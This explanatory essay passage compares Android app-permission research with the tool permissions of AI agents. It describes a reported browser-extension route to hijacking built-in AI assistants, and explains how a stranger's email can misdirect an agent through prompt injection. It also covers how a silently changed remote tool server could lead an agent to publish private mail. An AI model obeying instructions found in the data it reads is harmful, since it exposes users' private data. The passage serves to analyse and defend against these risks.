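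Felt and colleagues proposed that when an app receives a message from a less privileged one, the operating system should temporarily reduce the receiving app's permissions. This stopped all the attacks they had found, but some apps might have to request more permissions to keep working. An agent could similarly lose its permission to send after reading a stranger's email, which is close to what the Rule of Two requires.

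Apps can also share private data, which Felt and colleagues did not address. Akanji and colleagues, who measured silent expansion through permission groups, looked for such sharing in the same archive of apps. Android lets developers create their own permissions to guard their apps' data. Unless the developer chooses a stricter option, Android grants such a permission to any app that declares it, without asking the user or listing it in the settings.

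The researchers found 307 pairs of apps in which one guarded sensitive data this way and the other, signed by a different developer, contained code to access it. They could test 39 of the pairs on a phone with Android 16. For each pair, they let the first app collect the data, then built a test app with no sensitive permissions of its own. The test app retrieved the data in all 39 cases. In 30 of them, Android would normally have protected the data with a permission prompt. These included 12 cases involving contacts and eight involving login credentials.

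The 307 pairs are very few among nearly six million apps, although the search would have missed some. The tests prove that the data was accessible, but not that anyone misused it. Some developers may have intended to share the data, but a user who let one app read their contacts had not agreed to let the other app have them.

The developer of the receiving app may not know either. Akanji and colleagues could trace the code responsible in 273 pairs, and in 253 of them at least some of it came from another company's library.

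### When the platform changes around an old permission

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported in September that researchers had used ordinary extension permissions to reach the AI assistants built into five browser products. No attacks beyond these demonstrations were known. Google had fixed the flaw in Chrome in January, and Microsoft in Edge in July.

Permission to change web pages became more powerful once browsers had assistants that could act for the user. An extension could gain this power without an update, so Chrome's check for new permissions would not detect the change. The mail connector could gain power the same way if the user approved it when the agent had no other tools and the vendor later gave the agent a web browser. The old approval would then cover a riskier combination of tools.

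### Where the phone comparison is weak

An Android app's developer decides how it combines its permissions, and researchers can search the code for dangerous paths before anyone runs it. An agent's model instead chooses the sequence of tool calls as it works, and Jiang and colleagues note that the wording of a request or the result of an earlier call can change it. Anthropic's Gmail connector has 24 tools, which allows 552 ordered pairs of different tools (24 × 23). Adding a connector with ten more tools raises the number to 1,122, too many for a person to review.

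Agents can also follow instructions in the data they read. A messaging app displays a text from a stranger but doesn't carry out instructions in it. To exploit permission re-delegation, an attacker needed an app on the phone and a second app that accepted its requests, whereas an email may be enough to misdirect an agent. Older websites had a similar flaw that let text typed into a form run as a database command, so Shen and colleagues overstate the difference when they consider this a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. Programmers can prevent the database flaw by keeping commands separate from data, but nobody has found an equally reliable method for language models.

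Finally, an Android update normally leaves a new package that a phone can check and researchers can archive. Akanji and colleagues could study 12 years of changes because those packages still existed. A remote tool server can change without leaving anything on the user's device. For example, the website connector might save the agent's posts as private drafts until its developer changes the server to publish them immediately. The agent could then make private mail public, even though the user had installed nothing new.
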